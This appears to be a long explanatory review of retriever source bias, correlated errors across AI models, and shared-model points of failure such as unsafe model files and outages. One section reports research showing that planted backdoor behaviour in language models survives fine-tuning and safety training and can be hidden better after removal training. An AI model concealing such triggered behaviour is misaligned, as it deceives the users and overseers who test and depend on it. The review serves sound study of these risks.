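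Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test and got the same result. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and relevant passages, the retriever ANCE ranked the correct human-written passage first for 15.3% of queries and its machine-written paraphrase first for 24.7%. A useful page could therefore rank below a paraphrase of it in search results.

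Word matching doesn't have this problem in the same form. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that whether BM25 ranks human or machine-written text higher depends on who writes the query. Earlier tests had suggested that it favours human text. BM25 and three similar formulas did rank human passages higher when people wrote the queries, but they ranked machine-written passages higher when GPT-4 rephrased them. The formulas reward passages whose words resemble those of the query.

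Researchers first attributed source bias in neural retrievers to the pretrained model. Dai and colleagues suggested that retrievers built on BERT favour text from large generators because the two kinds of network are similar. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued that such retrievers overrate text with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Generators choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. If BERT learned to favour predictable text in pretraining and retrievers built on it inherited this preference, source bias would be a clear case of bias transfer.

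### Testing the same retrievers before and after MS MARCO

The early studies tested finished retrievers, almost all of which developers had fine-tuned on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. Any preference the studies found could therefore have come from the fine-tuning rather than the pretrained model.

Xion and Nejdl therefore tested four retrievers before and after training on the human relevance judgements in MS MARCO. All four could already find passages without that training. The tests used SciFact and NQ320K, a set of questions with passages that answer them. Their measure is the human score minus the machine score, as a percentage of the average of the two, so a negative number means a preference for machine-written text. For ANCE on SciFact, this is (15.3 − 24.7) / 20.0, or −47%. The table gives the results for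 the top-ranked passage.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9 | −25.5 | +17.7 | −22.6 |
| E5 | −117.2 | −37.7 | +51.0 | −17.2 |
| AugTriever (TQGen+) | −11.3 | −75.9 | −95.6 | +7.4 |
| AugTriever (Hybrid-All) | +8.4 | −71.4 | −91.3 | −5.3 |

Four of the eight results favoured machine-written text before training on MS MARCO, and seven did afterwards. Xion and Nejdl overstate the effect when they conclude that MS MARCO "consistently" shifts rankings towards such text, because three of the eight results moved the other way. The training seems to have made the retrievers' very different preferences more similar.

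Some of the numbers also depend on few queries. After training on MS MARCO, the first AugTriever model ranked the correct human passage first for only 9 of SciFact's 300 queries (3.0%) and the machine-written one first for 20 (6.7%), and the −75.9 is based on those counts. Contriever is the better example because it still worked well after the training. It ranked the human passage first for 83 queries and the machine-written one first for 68 before the training, compared with 72 and 93 afterward.

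A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports the main point. It tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets and scored the top five results for each query. It gave the passage in position i a weight of 1 / log₂(1 + i), so that earlier results count for more. The score is the human-written passages' share of the total weight minus the machine-written passages' share. If machine-written passages take positions 1, 3 and 5, the score is about 0.36 − 0.64, or −0.28.

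Developers had trained five of the retrievers heavily on relevance data. All 70 results for these five were negative, although a few were too small to be statistically significant. The other eight retrievers had mixed preferences.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned three retrievers with no such training on MS MARCO. Of the 42 results, the number that favoured machine-written text rose from 16 to 38. In 8 of the 42, the score moved towards human text, mostly where the retriever had strongly favoured machine-written text before fine-tuning. SimCSE, one of the three retrievers, had favoured human text on 13 of the 14 datasets, but after fine-tuning it favoured machine-written text on 13 and scored the two equally on the other.

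### How relevance data could teach the preference

Fine-tuning for retrieval gives a model a query, a passage that people marked as relevant and some passages that they didn't. The model learns to score the relevant passage above the others, using whatever helps to tell them apart. Ideally this is the passage's meaning, but if relevant passages also tend to be more fluent, the model can do slightly better in training by giving fluent passages higher scores.

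Huang and colleagues found that the relevant passages in MS MARCO were more predictable and used slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differed from human ones in the same two ways. They also found that replacing a human passage with its machine-written version moves the embedding in a fairly constant direction, which partly matches the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages.

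Predictability alone can't be the explanation, though. Its correlation with the retrievers' scores was at most 0.033 in size, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation. Xion and Nejdl also found that the passage more predictable to a retriever got the higher score only about half the time, as would happen by chance. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Huang and colleagues treat perplexity as just one example of many surface differences that they could not list.

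Better evidence comes from changing the training data. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT retrievers on MS MARCO but took the irrelevant examples from passages marked as relevant to other queries, which made the relevant and irrelevant examples equally polished. The average bias score was −0.023, compared with −0.109 when the irrelevant examples came from the wider collection. The first method reduced the bias but also made the retrievers worse at finding the right passage. Changing the examples also changes how hard they are, and Huang and colleagues accept that relevance training may not be the only cause of the bias.

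They also found a way to reduce the bias without retraining. If n is a vector of length 1 pointing from human-written to machine-written text, an engineer can replace each passage embedding v with v − (v · n)n, which removes the part of v that points along n. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and n = (1, 0), the result is (0, 0.8). On five datasets, this left between 10% and 67% of the original bias, depending on the retriever.

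### A bias that the pretrained model lacked

Before its relevance training, SimCSE would have passed a test for source bias, a preference for machine-written text. A company that ran this test and then fine-tuned the model on MS MARCO would still have ended up with a biased retriever. Another company could fine-tune an unrelated base model on the same dataset and get much the same bias, even though the two systems would share no parameters.

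The choice of dataset can also shift the preference toward human text. When Xion and Nejdl fine-tuned their four retrievers on human passages from NQ320K, all four came to favour human text on that dataset. Fine-tuning on machine-written versions of the passages instead produced a preference for machine text in seven of eight cases across the two datasets. As more of the web is machine-written, developers who collect training data from it could unintentionally strengthen the preference for machine text.

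Google trains its own ranking models on clicks and raters' judgements, so these experiments don't show that Google Search favours machine-written pages. But if users tend to click on smoothly written pages, DeepRank and RankEmbedBERT could learn to rank such pages higher, even if BERT had no bias towards them.

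## When many systems make the same mistakes

Several retrievers came to favour machine-written text after training on the same dataset, MS MARCO. Each would have had that fault even if no other retriever existed. So a critic who calls wide sharing a safety problem in itself has to show that the same fault does more harm when many systems have it at once, not just that products inherit faults.

Researchers discuss this under the name algorithmic monoculture, which means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on closely related ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field holds the same crop. The argument against monoculture has three premises:

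1. Many products share a model.
2. Sharing makes their errors coincide.
3. Errors that coincide do more harm than the same number of scattered errors.

Company statements and court records confirm that products share models, although what they share ranges from identical parameters to only a common supplier. Whether the products make the same errors as a result seems to depend on how developers adapt the model. Shared errors are worse than separate ones mainly when people would have tried a second product.

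### Measuring shared failure

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term outcome homogenization for cases in which every system fails the same people. It measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. The expected share is the product of the systems' failure rates.

Suppose three products each fail 10% of users. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.1% of users (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they fail exactly the same users, that share is 10%, which is 100 times as high.

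| | Independent failures | Identical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Users whom all three products fail | 0.1% | 10% |
| Users whom at least one product fails | 27.1% | 10% |
| Average accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Homogenization ratio | 1 | 100 |

Nobody could tell these two situations apart by testing one product at a time.

The ratio is easy to misread because its maximum rises as products improve. If each product failed only 1% of users, identical failures would give a ratio of 10,000, although far fewer people would be without a working product. The share of people whom every system fails is the better measure of harm, and the ratio shows how much of that share comes from overlap.

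### Shared data and shared models

Bommasani and colleagues first tested whether sharing training data raises the ratio. They trained several simple models on records about people, with each model predicting something different, such as whether a person has a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same records, and in the other, each model learned from its own batch from the same pool.

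Accuracy was almost the same whether or not the models shared records. But the models that shared records had a higher ratio across three datasets and four types of model, with some exceptions. The ratio was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed near 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

Sharing a foundation model had a less consistent effect. In the image test, networks judged whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some networks started from the parameters of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text from the web, while others had the same design but started from random parameters. The networks that started from random parameters had the highest ratio, although they should have had the lowest if a shared foundation model makes failures coincide.

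Bommasani and colleagues suspect that these networks picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, the only images they were trained on, and that CLIP's much larger training set kept the others from doing the same. If they are right, sharing a foundation model can make products fail together less often, because the products then depend less on a small dataset that they also share.

The method of adaptation also mattered. Networks that kept CLIP's parameters fixed and trained only a new output layer failed together more than networks that were fully fine-tuned. The same was true of RoBERTa on four text tasks, although those texts came from different sources, so the comparison covers groups, not individuals. The number of shared parameters doesn't explain the pattern, because a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as much homogenization as full fine-tuning,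 which can change all of them.

These results fit the earlier finding that fine-tuning replaces much of a base model's bias while prompting preserves most of it. Companies that rent a model and only write instructions for it don't change its parameters, so their products may well share more failures than two separately fine-tuned copies of BERT. This is an inference, because the experiments didn't include prompting.

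### Commercial systems that fail together

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial services that recognise spoken commands, read emotions from faces or judge whether a text is positive or negative. They used a three-year audit that compared three companies' services for each task.

On the WAIMAI set of reviews, the services of Amazon, Baidu and Google had error rates of 11.0%, 15.1% and 18.1%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.3% of the reviews. They were all wrong on 6.5%, about 22 times as many. On all eleven datasets, the three services were wrong together more often than they would have been with independent errors.

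Improvements to one service did little to fix the inputs that all three got wrong. Amazon's service later corrected 303 of its errors on WAIMAI, but none were on reviews that both competitors had also got wrong. On average across the audit, these shared failures made up 27% of the errors a service could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct. Most corrections therefore helped people who could already have got a right answer from another service.

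These services came from competing companies, and the audit didn't establish that they shared a model. Shared failure therefore looks more widespread than shared models, so using more models might not remove much of it. People also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. When Toups and colleagues compared skin-disease models with dermatologists, the dermatologists' results were more homogeneous than the models'. Only the models' results were more homogeneous on darker skin than on lighter skin.

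### The objection from difficulty

Systems with nothing in common can still fail together because some inputs are hard for all of them. Software engineers learned this from the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent (Ghanem, *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, 2026). A likely reason, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), is that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way.

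Differences in query difficulty can raise the ratio even when no product influences another. In the example of the three products, suppose half of all queries are easy and no product ever fails on them. On the other half, each product fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. Each still fails on 10% of queries overall, but all three fail on 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4%, so the ratio is 4.

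Jo, Garg and Raghavan applied this objection to language models in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026). They estimated each test question's difficulty and measured how much more the models agreed than difficulty would predict. Much of the excess agreement earlier studies had reported disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than predicted.

Their next experiment weakened that conclusion. When they compared only OpenAI's models, which are likely to have much in common, the excess agreement also vanished. The method had estimated difficulty from those models alone, so it counted their shared weaknesses as hard questions. When they added other companies' models, the excess agreement returned. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell which explanation is right for the models they tested. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of shared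 errors.

Toups and colleagues deliberately did not correct for difficulty, because what is hard for one kind of model may be easy for another, or for a person. They had no trouble labelling the faces that all three services got wrong.

If every product fails a user, that user has no reason to care which side is right. The dispute matters more to a company deciding whether to pay for another model, because the extra model won't help with questions that are hard for all models.

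### Language models from different companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of several hundred language models on multiple-choice tests. On a test with four options per question, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On a harder test, mostly with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

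Shared developers and architectures explain some of this agreement. On the harder test, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models built on the same architecture. But more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, the models companies most want to use also differ least in their mistakes.

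Company names can also be a poor guide to what models have in common. A Google model and one from Writer, a smaller company, chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three language models made highly correlated errors in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined each error as the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The errors correlated at 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini.

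These numbers probably exaggerate how much the models have in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors under this definition, because the same events would surprise both. Spiro calls the three models "a single oracle with noise", which is too strong a conclusion from this measure alone. Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on Metaculus had moved towards the models' after ChatGPT came out, and detected no such effect after accounting for both groups' movement towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

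If knowing who made the models does little to predict which ones will fail together, the similarity of their answers may predict it better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of answers compressed together. Two texts that share phrasing and structure compress into a smaller file than two unrelated texts. To remove the effects of length and of which characters the answers used, they compared each result with the result for shuffled versions of the same answers.

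When two models' answers compressed poorly together, the models also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests, though the average correlation was modest (−0.22). Differences in the answers' meaning predicted no further reduction. Majority votes by groups of five models chosen to differ on the compression measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than votes by equally capable groups. A company could use this method to choose a second model without knowing how it was trained.

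### Training accurate models that fail on different people

Developers might also try to train models that don't fail together, even with only one dataset. In the theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning* (November 2026), Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold find that success depends on whether the errors come from the data or from chance in the training process.

Suppose a group of qualified applicants makes up one in a thousand people, and a developer trains on 1,000 records. The chance that the records include nobody from that group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the data contain no evidence about the group, and every model trained on them may reject its members, however many the developer trains. With 5,000 records, the chance falls to about 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of a joint failure to γ requires increasing the amount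 of data by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

When an error comes from chance, such as the random numbers that start the training, training again on the same data with new random numbers can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for "replicable" methods, which almost always produce the same model from different samples if the random numbers are the same. Because the sample hardly affects the result, most of the variation must come from the random numbers, so a new run on old data is nearly as good as a run on new data. The chance that all the models fail the same person then shrinks exponentially with the number of runs.

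The theorems are about models that give yes-or-no answers, and nobody has proved the same results for large language models. Still, the distinction is useful for search. If a fact is missing from the public web, it is probably missing from every company's training data, so another company's model won't supply it.

### When coinciding errors do more harm

When a user needs only one product that works, errors shared by every product are worse than errors scattered among them. Someone whose voice one assistant can't recognise can buy another, unless they all fail on the same voice. In the three-product example, 10% of users have no working product if the failures are identical, compared with 0.1% if they are independent.

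However, identical failures also leave 90% of users with no failure at all, compared with 72.9% when failures are independent. If every failure does the same damage regardless of what the other products do, the total harm is equal. Many people who search read one answer and stop. For them, it makes no difference whether an assistant they never open would have made the same mistake. (A simultaneous breakdown, in which every product fails at the same moment, is a different danger.)

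Most of the debate about harm has been about hiring, where the main worry is that an applicant rejected by a shared algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing changes who those ten are, but doesn't necessarily make them more likely to come from a disadvantaged group.

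The reply works for jobs but not for people who use search. A correct answer for one user takes nothing away from another, so more varied errors could leave fewer people without a correct answer. The reply works better for websites, because a results page has only about ten places and some sites must be left out. If every search engine used the same ranking, the same sites would be left out everywhere, while different rankings would leave out other sites instead.

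Screening for interviews falls in between. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. With random rankings, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Hedden and Raghavan would probably answer that an interview is of little use to someone who still doesn't get a job.

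### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Sharing a ranking can also lower the quality of the people firms hire. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Each firm can use its own evaluator's list or a vendor's list, which is the same for both firms.

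Suppose there are three candidates, Ann, Ben and Cal, worth 3, 2 and 1 to whichever firm hires them. In one of the models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a list less likely by a fixed factor. If the factor for the firms' own evaluators is 2, the six possible lists have these chances:

| List | Pairs in the wrong order | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 0 | 8/21 |
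| Ann, Cal, Ben | 1 | 4/21 |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | 1 | 4/21 |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | 2 | 2/21 |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | 2 | 2/21 |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | 3 | 1/21 |

An evaluator puts Ann first in 12 of 21 cases (57%). If the vendor's factor is 2.2, its list is more accurate, and Ann comes first 60% of the time.

If both firms use the vendor's list, they hire its top two, so Ann is not hired whenever she is last, which happens 12.4% of the time. If the firms use their own evaluators, Ann is not hired only when both firms choose someone else. Either the first firm picks Ben (6/21) and the second ranks Cal above Ann (5/21), or the first picks Cal (3/21) and the second ranks Ben above Ann (7/21). The total probability is 51/441, or 11.6%. The evaluators are individually worse than the vendor's list, but the firms using them miss the best candidate less often because the second firm evaluates her independently.

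The next table gives the average value of a firm's hire, depending on what each firm uses.

| | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 2.241 | 2.227 |
| Firm uses the vendor | 2.282 | 2.239 |

Each firm does better using the vendor's list whatever the other firm does, so both use it. Each then gets 2.239, but would have got 2.241 if neither had used it.

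The loss here is only about 0.1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with different assumptions in which the loss is about 4%, and they describe a common ranking model in which sharing has no such effect. If the vendor's list is much more accurate than the evaluators', sharing it is better, and a perfect list would get Ann and Ben hired every time.

Later work suggests the loss is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose "a grave risk to the overall welfare" there, though it leaves open how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture. Raghavan himself has become less worried. He and Hedden point out that one algorithm can combine many independent assessments. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average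 of all the firms' scores hired slightly better people than firms that each used their own score, and firms that shared a single score did worst.

Quality falls, then, because independent information is lost, and a company can avoid that loss even within one product. Google's ranking combines a hundred or more signals, so it is closer to the shared average than to the single score, although at least two of its important signals depend on BERT.

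The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is about learning over time. In another simulation, people repeatedly choose between two options, and each picks whichever has the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, a few early bad results can lead them all to abandon the better option permanently. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all have the same bad luck, and together they identified the better option more often. Search engines learn partly from clicks, and a page near the bottom of the results gets few. If several engines relied on one ranking, a good page ranked too low would have fewer chances to get the clicks that could move it up.

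### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose someone reads a claim in an AI Overview and asks the Gemini app, which runs on a different branch of the same model family, whether it is true. If the app agrees, its answer may add little evidence for the claim.

Statisticians express this as an effective sample size. If N estimates have errors of equal variance and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N times the variance of one estimate. For independent errors, it is 1 / N. The N correlated estimates are therefore worth as much as

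N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on questions about common misconceptions. Errors from separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679. At that correlation, ten runs count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 independent ones, and even a million would count as less than 1.5. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.396, so ten models would count as about 2.2 independent ones. Two runs of the same model would count as about 1.2, and two different models as about 1.4.

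Post-training seems partly responsible. In one model family, training on people's preferences between answers raised the correlation between runs of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80.

Effective sample size is designed for averages, such as several estimates of a price. To check a single claim, the searcher needs to know how often the assistant will accept a falsehood that the search answer has already stated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, the share that both accept is

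p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

The measured ρ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The table shows how many of a hypothetical search model's mistakes various assistants would catch if it accepted 10% of false claims.

| Assistant | False claims it accepts | Correlation | Mistakes caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes exactly the same errors | 10% | 1 | 0 |
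| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 58 |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 67 |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 71 |
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 90 |

Even a related assistant is worth asking, since it would catch more than half of the mistakes. An equally accurate model from another company would be somewhat better, but halving the assistant's error rate would help slightly more than switching to a different model family.

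The measured benefit of changing families was even smaller. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. Another way of reading the models' judgements reversed the order, giving 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different ones. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of models matters far more than whether they come from the same family. These figures come from classifiers that read open models' internal activity while the models judged fixed claims. People who use an assistant see only what it writes, and correlations between written answers may differ.

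Two other experiments also give only limited support for asking another company's model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents and had language models review them. One review by the original model in a fresh session plus one by a different model found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from its difference from the original.

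Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, had some models propose evidence for or against 300 real claims and another model audit that evidence. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the verdicts more accurate, nor did it make them more independent of the verdicts a single model gave on the same claims. This may be because all the models read the same passages.

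Two systems that a person uses to check a claim may also read the same passages. When the man in the fraud case posed as a football player, any company's assistant could have found his posts and repeated them. A second model is more useful when the first has misread an accurate page, as in the overview that wrongly placed Artemis II in lunar orbit, because the second may read the page correctly.

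None of these studies measured how often the Gemini app repeats an AI Overview's mistakes. Ghanem proposes a test for software that would also work here. A researcher would compare how often the app accepts false claims from overviews with how often it accepts similar false claims from elsewhere. If the first rate were three times the second, the app would be a much weaker check on overviews than its general accuracy suggests.

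Searchers can run a simpler test by asking an assistant about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations. If it agrees with both, it is wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use the same idea to find two models' shared errors without knowing the right answers, but the method misses errors when both models consistently affirm the false claim and reject the true one.

When a claim matters, opening the cited page is probably a better check than asking another model, because the searcher can see what the source says and who wrote it. If the source itself is doubtful, the searcher needs evidence from elsewhere, such as the team's own list of players.

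## One model as a single point of failure

A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. When products share a model, one upstream event, such as an outage or a bad update, can stop them all or make them fail on questions they answered correctly the day before. Asking a second assistant about a doubtful claim helps only if that assistant is still working. Correlated errors, by contrast, are lasting weaknesses, as when two products name Sydney as Australia's capital month after month.

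In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that widespread reliance on a few models "creates single points of failure". They argue that a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. It is hard to dispute that this can happen, but most of the research they cite for it is about something else. They cite Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof about hiring, as well as *Picking on the Same Person*, which measured standing errors and found that sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on them. They also cite a philosophical argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman about people whom one arbitrary algorithm shuts out everywhere.

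Bengio and colleagues add that separately built models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways, a point based on research comparing models' internal representations. Similar representations might well give two models the same weaknesses, but an outage at one company wouldn't stop the other company's model. None of this research counts upstream events or the products they affect, so evidence about these has to come from actual cases.

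### Average loss and extreme loss

Suppose 100 products are each down 1% of the time. On average one is down, whether the products fail independently or all depend on a single model that is down 1% of the time. But when a shared model fails, all 100 products go down at once. The standard deviation measures how far the number of products down typically is from its average. For n products that each fail with probability p, it is √(np(1 − p)) if they fail independently and n√(p(1 − p)) if they always fail together. With 100 products, that is about 1 for independent failures and about 10 for shared ones.

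| | Independent failures | Half from the shared model | All from the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number down | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Chance that at least one is down | 63% | 40% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are down | Practically zero | 0.5% | 1% |
| Average of the number squared | 2 | 51 | 100 |

In the middle column, half of each product's failures come from the shared model and half from its own faults. Halving the shared failures lowers the standard deviation only from 10 to 7, because most of the variation still comes from the rare occasions when every product fails at once. A group of products can therefore have many separate faults and still have a serious single point of failure.

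Sharing one model also makes it much rarer for any product to be down. As with shared errors, whether this is a bad trade depends on whether people have another product to turn to. If harm is proportional to the number of products down, only the average number down matters. If harm grew with the square of that number, the last row of the table would apply, and sharing would make the expected harm 50 times as large. The square is only an illustration, and the true relationship probably differs a good deal between, say, a chat assistant and a system that screens emergency calls.

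### Unsafe model files

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces what happened to 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. In most of the cases the researchers examined closely, the danger came from the file rather than from what the model had learned. Some file formats can hold code as well as parameters, and a computer may run that code when it opens the file.

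| Where the flagged models turned up | Count |
|---|---|
| Flagged models that public code on GitHub refers to | 3,757 (22.1%) |
| Code repositories with at least one reference | 5,040 |
| Individual references in the code | 21,313 |
| Software packages from repositories with references | 185 |
| Models that developers fine-tuned from a flagged one | 419 |
| Applications on Hugging Face with references | 1,239 |

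These large numbers combine thousands of small points of failure. The flagged model with the most references is a test file that developers mainly use to check their own software. The next most referenced is a classifier that judges whether a text is positive or negative, built on a smaller model distilled from BERT. It appears in 449 repositories, about 9% of the total, and in 82 applications. Developers have also fine-tuned it into 24 other models. One unsafe file can therefore reach hundreds of projects, but far from all of them.

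Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a reference in the code doesn't prove that anyone opened the file, let alone that an attacker exploited it. They also rely on an automatic scanner, which can be wrong. More worryingly, when they looked closely at 289 of the models, they found 553 places where a program would load a flagged model in the dangerous way, either with a function that had no safeguard or with the safeguard missing or switched off. They found no check on where the model had come from in any of the recurring code patterns.

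Fine-tuned models can inherit this danger, but if a developer saves the fine-tuned version in a safer format that stores only numbers, the new file won't contain the instructions, even though its parameters come from the flagged file. Opening the original file is still a risk. Of the 24 models based on the classifier, only four used a safer format.

### Behaviour planted in the weights

A safer file format does not protect against tampering with the model's parameters. A model with planted behaviour works normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger, so the model can pass every check and still carry the fault into many companies' products.

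How far a fault in a shared model spreads depends largely on whether it survives fine-tuning, and research shows that it can. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), by Keita Kurita, Paul Michel and Graham Neubig, showed that behaviour planted in models including BERT remained after fine-tuning for tasks such as spam detection. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, found that planted behaviour could also survive the usual safety training for chat assistants, and that it was most persistent in the largest models. One kind of training meant to remove the behaviour made the models better at hiding it.

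Fine-tuning probably replaces only the behavior its examples cover, and those examples almost never contain an attacker's trigger. This would explain why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning that replaces much of the base model's bias.

The researchers planted the behaviour themselves in these experiments, so the results don't show how often attackers do it. Nguyen and colleagues examined 289 models closely, and the scanner had flagged none of them for hidden triggers. That is weak reassurance, because the scanner checks for suspicious changes to a model's structure, not for tampering with the training data.

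### Outages

On 20 April 2026, ChatGPT returned errors to some users, mostly in South America, India and Europe, for about an hour and 40 minutes. OpenAI (2026) reported that people also had trouble logging in to its programming tool Codex and its developer platform. Login failures across several products suggest a fault in a shared account system, in which case the models themselves may have been working normally.

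A wider failure followed on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok were all down on the same morning. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. Cursor, an AI agent for programmers, also went down, even though it had more than one supplier. According to 9to5Google, Cursor attributed its outage to the failures of Claude and Grok. Users also complained about Gemini that morning, but Google never reported an outage.

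Coincidence is a poor explanation for the overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. If three services were each down 1% of the time and failed independently, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year, so a 15-minute overlap would happen roughly once in 30 years. Yet according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers had identified no common cause. They may have relied on the same cloud or network service without saying so. People who couldn't reach one assistant may also have rushed to the others and overloaded them, in which case one company's outage can cause another's even if they share only customers.

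Outages seem to be getting more frequent, although the best-known figures exaggerate the trend. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports the number of days on which one of four AI apps drew more than ten times its usual volume of user complaints. There were six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, and its complaints nearly tripled between February and March. But Claude's audience was growing quickly, and more users would produce more complaints even if the service failed no more often.

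The damage from an outage depends on what a product does when the model doesn't answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, studied 523 applications built on a new type of model that returns a decision and a probability instead of text. Developers use these models for tasks such as approving or blocking actions. Of the 1,359 security weaknesses they catalogued, 77 arose because the application carried on unsafely when the model returned an error or was unavailable. One application used the model to check whether a program could delete a research draft. When the provider rejected the application's request without returning a decision, the application showed a warning but approved the deletion.

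When a search engine loses its language model, its results get worse until the model is restored. If many applications rely on the same model for safety checks and keep running when those checks fail, a single outage would disable the safety checks in all of them at once.

### Withdrawals and updates

A supplier can also end a service on purpose. In August 2025 Microsoft retired the interface that other companies' software used to fetch Bing's search results. Small search engines and AI products that had paid for those results needed another source. The replacement Microsoft recommended passes the results to a language model inside Microsoft's own cloud service, so it is little use to a company that wants to rank or display the links itself. Larger partners such as DuckDuckGo reportedly kept their access.

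Customers had about three months' notice, but unlike an outage, this was permanent. A company that holds its own copy of an openly released model, as Perplexity does, is safe from this kind of loss.

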